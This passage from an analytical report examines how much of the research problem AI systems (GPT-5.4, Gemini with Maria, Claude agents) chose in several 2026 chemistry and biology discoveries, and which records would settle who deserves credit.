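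The standard for success is unclear too. The companies treat OAI-M1-03 as a success because of TEMPO, although the laboratory never tested the proposal's main question at the planned copper loading. If OpenAI judged the other proposals the same way, "proven" may mean that the experiments produced something useful rather than that the original hypothesis was right.

### Who gets the credit in the preprint

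The preprint's text never mentions GPT-5.4 or Maria AI. Eight of its 22 authors share first authorship, seven from Molecule.one and one from OpenAI, and the acknowledgements include only the four outside chemists. Journals generally expect an author to take responsibility for the work, so leaving the model off the author list is unremarkable. But the paper also doesn't describe what the model did, even in the methods section.

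The omission affects the account of where the idea came from. Rzymkowski and colleagues explain that air can restore the copper but may also leave peroxides that damage the boronic acid, then write, "We therefore asked whether mild redox additives could improve" the reaction. GPT-5.4's final plan was based on a different question, whether air restores copper too slowly when there is very little of it. The trace does mention damage to the boronic acid, but mainly as a risk of adding oxidants. The preprint's question fits the eventual results better than GPT-5.4's did. Scientists often write introductions that build towards what they found, but here that replaces the model's question with one that sounds like the researchers' own.

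Elsewhere the same people give the model more credit. Byrski told Buntz that GPT-5.4 had proposed both the topic and the hypothesis. Ahmed El-Kishky, an OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the preprint, told Buntz that a model can "contribute across the research loop", but he also credited the specialised agents, the automated laboratory and the chemists.

In a second expert comment in XYZ, the commentator wrote that humans have so far been responsible for judging whether something is new enough for a patent, and that the law now needs to define the "authorial" role of an algorithm. Anyone trying to determine that role in the TEMPO finding would have to rely on OpenAI's announcement, the edited trace and the interviews, because the scientific paper attributes the research question to its human authors.

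## Autumn 2026: who chose the problem in the next AI discoveries

On 30 November 2026 Molecule.one announced another discovery, made with Google DeepMind. Google's model Gemini 4 Argon worked with Maria in place of GPT-5.4. Within 31 days the project produced a new way to join two common starting materials by a carbon–carbon bond, with every step in the same vessel. The companies named the process G-M1-001-RA and described it in a preprint, *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*.

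*Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026) reproduces in Ukrainian a TechCrunch account that presents the project as a test of whether an AI can come up with its own research ideas, and whether those ideas have scientific or commercial value. If that account is right, the October instruction did not name a reaction, whereas people's prompts in the Chan–Lam project did.

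### Joining two molecules by removing an atom

Gemini and Maria proposed deleting one nitrogen atom from a molecule to join two common building blocks carbon to carbon. The building blocks were probably aldehydes and amines, since the trade report *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* (2026) lists both among its subjects, along with amination.

Drug chemists often join molecules through nitrogen because the reaction is easy. An aldehyde, which ends in a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen, reacts readily with an amine. A reducing agent then turns the result into a larger amine in which nitrogen links the two halves. A direct link between two carbon atoms is often harder to make and usually needs special starting materials, such as boronic acids.

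For example, benzaldehyde and benzylamine combine into dibenzylamine, which has a molecular mass of 197. Removing the nitrogen and its hydrogen leaves bibenzyl, with a mass of 182. In one known approach, a reagent attaches a second nitrogen atom to the first, the two nitrogens leave as nitrogen gas, and the two carbon fragments bond to each other.

Chemists call this skeletal editing because it alters the framework of a molecule rather than the groups attached to it. Doing it in one pot means they don't have to purify the intermediate, but leftovers from each step remain in the mixture during the next, so an ingredient that the first step needs may ruin the second.

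### What people asked for

On 2 October the companies asked Gemini and Maria for several new ideas, as a professor might ask a doctoral student. Sizov reports that they also gave some guidance, saying that the system could consider new reagents that might make a new reaction possible and that its protocol had to work in one pot. Three days later it had the nitrogen idea and a detailed plan.

In the invented example, Ewa's supervisor assigned her amide formation. If the supervisor had asked only for a new reaction that works in one flask, and mentioned that the newer reagents were worth a look, Ewa would also have chosen the reaction class.

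How much that matters depends on the exact wording of the hint about reagents. A general suggestion to consider new ones leaves the choice of reaction to the system. But some reagents have essentially one use. If people suggested a reagent known for deleting nitrogen from amines, they had all but named the reaction, and the system's own contribution began with finding a use for that reaction.

Accounts of the instruction already differ. *Искусственный интеллект ускоряет научные открытия* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, says that the system was assigned to develop a method for removing a nitrogen atom and joining two fragments. If so, people chose the reaction class and most of the hypothesis. The article is weaker evidence than the TechCrunch account because it relies on another outlet's retelling. It also says that the project was meant to test whether an AI could find a new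 reaction by itself, which makes little sense if people had specified the reaction. Probably someone along the way reported the system's answer as its assignment, an easy mistake once a project has succeeded.

In either case, the wish for a new reaction came from people. Molecule.one published a post in October on seeking a new reaction class, and the requirement for a single pot reflects a manufacturer's concern with cost. Piotr Byrski told TechCrunch that the company had built its laboratory for AI models to use, because automating one step of an ordinary laboratory only moves the bottleneck to the next. The company also published a post in September on running a laboratory for an AI. Even so, the equipment limited what the system could sensibly propose, as it had in the Chan–Lam project.

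Sizov does not say who picked the nitrogen idea from the several that the companies had requested. Maria's laboratory plan came a week after the idea, which was enough time for chemists to read and compare proposals. If they chose this one out of ten, they helped choose the reaction class, even though none of them had thought of it.

### A failed screen and a human diagnosis

On 12 October, Maria AI planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists adjusted the plan. Maria Lab ran the experiments two days later. The analysis was ready six days after that and showed some promising intermediates that still contained their nitrogen.

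Chemists tested the products and found that the cause was an incompatibility between two starting ingredients used in nearly all the experiments. According to the preprint, neither the people nor the system had noticed this beforehand. One experiment in the system's plan had worked, and it lacked one of the two ingredients.

The failure shows a limit to the argument that running many experiments makes unlikely ideas worth trying. If each of 384 experiments had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99³⁸⁴, or about 98%. But if 380 of them shared an ingredient that ruined the reaction, only four could work, and the chance would fall to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. These numbers are invented, but the real screen had the same weakness. It succeeded mainly because the system had varied the ingredient at least once.

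The chemists then ran several experiments on their own and used Gemini and Maria for a second automated set. They told the system to vary the troublesome ingredient and adjust other conditions. This time 37 of 96 reactions worked. In one of the last runs, the laboratory tried seven reactions in a single pot, and six gave the intended change.

By 1 November, according to Сизов, the results covered a wide range of starting materials. The count of 37 depends on how much product the companies required to call a reaction a success, and the TechCrunch account gives no yields. Seven one-pot reactions is also a small number, especially if the team picked the most promising pairs. The results came from the companies' own laboratory, as the TEMPO results did in June.

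The trade report adds that the process gives drug-like structures, most of which have no exact match in Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0, two catalogues of molecules that suppliers expect to be able to make on request. Suppliers compile these catalogues largely by applying established reactions to chemicals in stock, so a new reaction should produce many molecules the catalogues lack. The finding supports the claim that the reaction is different, but it is weaker evidence that anyone needs the products.

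The companies also acknowledged that the system had hallucinated when interpreting some of the papers it cited. Such errors matter most at the start of a project, because a system that misreads the literature may label a solved problem as open or report a precedent for a reagent that has none. The companies thought more computing power would remove some of the flaws, but they also wanted better methods for directing the agents.

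### One more level than in the Chan–Lam project

The table compares the two projects, using the TechCrunch account for G-M1-001-RA.

| Level | Chan–Lam project | G-M1-001-RA |
|---|---|---|
| Area | People | People |
| Reaction class | People | System, after a hint about reagents |
| Aim | Mostly people | People: a new and useful reaction in one pot |
| Substrate class | System | System |
| Hypothesis | System, after chemists asked for different conditions | System |
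| Experimental design | System, with corrections | System for the first screen; chemists directed the second |
| Which proposals to test | Both | Unclear |

The system chose more of the research problem in October than in March, because in October it also chose the reaction class. Jastrzębski called the Chan–Lam objective "highly open-ended", but the phrase fits the October instruction better.

Gemini and Maria had more choice over the research problem than GPT-5.4 did, but they were not correspondingly more independent. GPT-5.4's plans needed corrections, but the first campaign found TEMPO without needing rescue. Gemini and Maria chose a more ambitious problem and then got stuck, and chemists worked out why. The companies still describe both projects as "near-autonomous".

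Nitrogen deletion was also a well-known goal. The preprint calls precise skeletal editing a "Holy Grail" of organic chemistry, so the system, like GPT-5.4 with its sulfonamides, chose a problem that chemists already wanted to solve. The system seems to have added the specific use, joining two cheap building blocks in one pot.

It is harder to say why the system selected this use. According to the preprint, many medicines and drug candidates contain the resulting structure, which makes the reaction commercially attractive. Сизов takes this as a sign that the AI has some sense of what human chemists look for. But people may have added this reason when they wrote the paper, as they may have added the medical reason for choosing sulfonamides.

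### Claude and the repeats in viral DNA

A dispute over the same question had begun in biology a few weeks earlier. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September by the American AI company Anthropic, introduced the company's new life sciences laboratory and reported one of its first results, a previously unknown enzyme system that Claude models had found with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

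CRISPR is part of the immune system of many bacteria, and researchers have turned it into a gene-editing tool. Biologists first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeated DNA. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one of Anthropic's agents spotted repeats "by eye" while looking through DNA databases. This presumably means that the agent noticed them in the sequence itself, without a program designed to detect them. The search took about 950 agents and 21 hours, according to the CNN story *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). The repeats were in the genetic code of viruses, and in early October nobody knew what the enzymes in the CRISPR-like system do.

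People had made the broad decisions. Anthropic formed the research group in the spring of 2026 and describes its focus as fundamental biology, including the search for uncharacterised protein families. This fixed the area, the kind of data and the kind of thing to look for, but not which family to pick or which feature of the DNA would make one stand out. If an agent picked out the repeats unprompted, that part of the problem was found rather than presented, in Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi's terms. Nobody had asked what these enzymes do, and the question is still open. The search resembles that of the Glasgow robot, which looked for any sign of a reaction, though the robot could mix only 18 chemicals.

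Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, doubted that the agents had so much freedom. Mestre told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Hunt reported that Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

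Anthropic had already responded to the suspicion of copying by saying that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, New York Times, 2026). If that is true, the agents did not get the Copenhagen work from those conversations. But this does not address Mestre's other point. A scientist at Anthropic who knew the field could have steered the agents towards repeats or a certain type of enzyme without having seen anything from Copenhagen.

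The phrase "high-level direction" does not settle this either, because it could describe very different instructions. It could mean a request to find undescribed protein families. Arguably, it could also mean a request to find undescribed enzymes whose genes lie beside repeated DNA, in which case a person would have designed the search and the agent would have carried it out. Anthropic's post also says that in its new way of working, agents collaborate with people "in every step of the process". That may be a general ambition rather than a description of this search, but it is consistent with people having given the agent plenty of guidance.

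The overlap with Copenhagen is weak evidence by itself, because two groups that search the same public databases for unusual systems will sometimes find the same one. If five undescribed systems stood out equally, two independent searches that each picked one would agree a fifth of the time. With a thousand such systems, they would agree one time in a thousand, and guidance or leakage would be a much better explanation. The overlap is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many such systems there are.

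### The records that would answer the question

Both disputes are about events that computers could have logged. The software that runs an agent has to send it every instruction as text, so saving the instructions takes almost no extra effort. The table shows which records would be relevant to each open question.

| Question | Record | What would favour the system | What would favour people |
|---|---|---|---|
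| How did Gemini arrive at nitrogen deletion? | The full instruction of 2 October, with every hint | A general mention of new reagents | A named reagent known for deleting nitrogen |
| Who picked that idea? | All the ideas, their rankings and the dated decision | It ranked first and went ahead automatically | Chemists picked it over higher-ranked ideas |
| Did people guide the Claude agents? | All instructions to the agents, before and during the 21 hours | Only requests for undescribed protein families | Mentions of repeats or of a type of enzyme |
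| Who saw that the repeats mattered? | The agent's first report and the replies to it | The agent flagged them and explained why | A scientist noticed them in a long list of results |

To tell who chose the problem, outsiders would need the record of the successful run and also the abandoned runs, or at least a count of them. Suppose a company tries 20 instructions, each pointing to a different part of chemistry, and announces the one that leads to a discovery. The log of that run would show a system choosing freely within a broad goal, but it would leave out the most important decision, which was the company's selection of one run out of 20.

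Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, imagines scientists choosing the experiments while the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. For TEMPO, such a record would have shown who or what raised the copper loading between the plan and the plates. But the record starts with the hypothesis, and the arguments over Gemini and Claude are about where the hypothesis came from. To cover that, it would also have to include the instruction and whatever the model had read.

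Companies have reasons to keep some of this private, since prompts may reveal commercial plans and unpublished ideas lose value once competitors can read them. A company could instead give its instructions to a journal or an outside scientist before a project starts, to be compared with the finished paper. This would miss some human influence, because people also steer a search through the databases and tools they provide and through conversations that no software records. But such a check would have quickly shown whether the October instruction mentioned nitrogen.

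Such records will matter more if laboratories run more of these projects at once. Jastrzębski told TechCrunch that thousands of automated research cycles could lead to an "alien science", with a process of discovery unlike the human one. A reporter can still ask the chemists what they told the system in two projects, but they may not remember what they told it in thousands.
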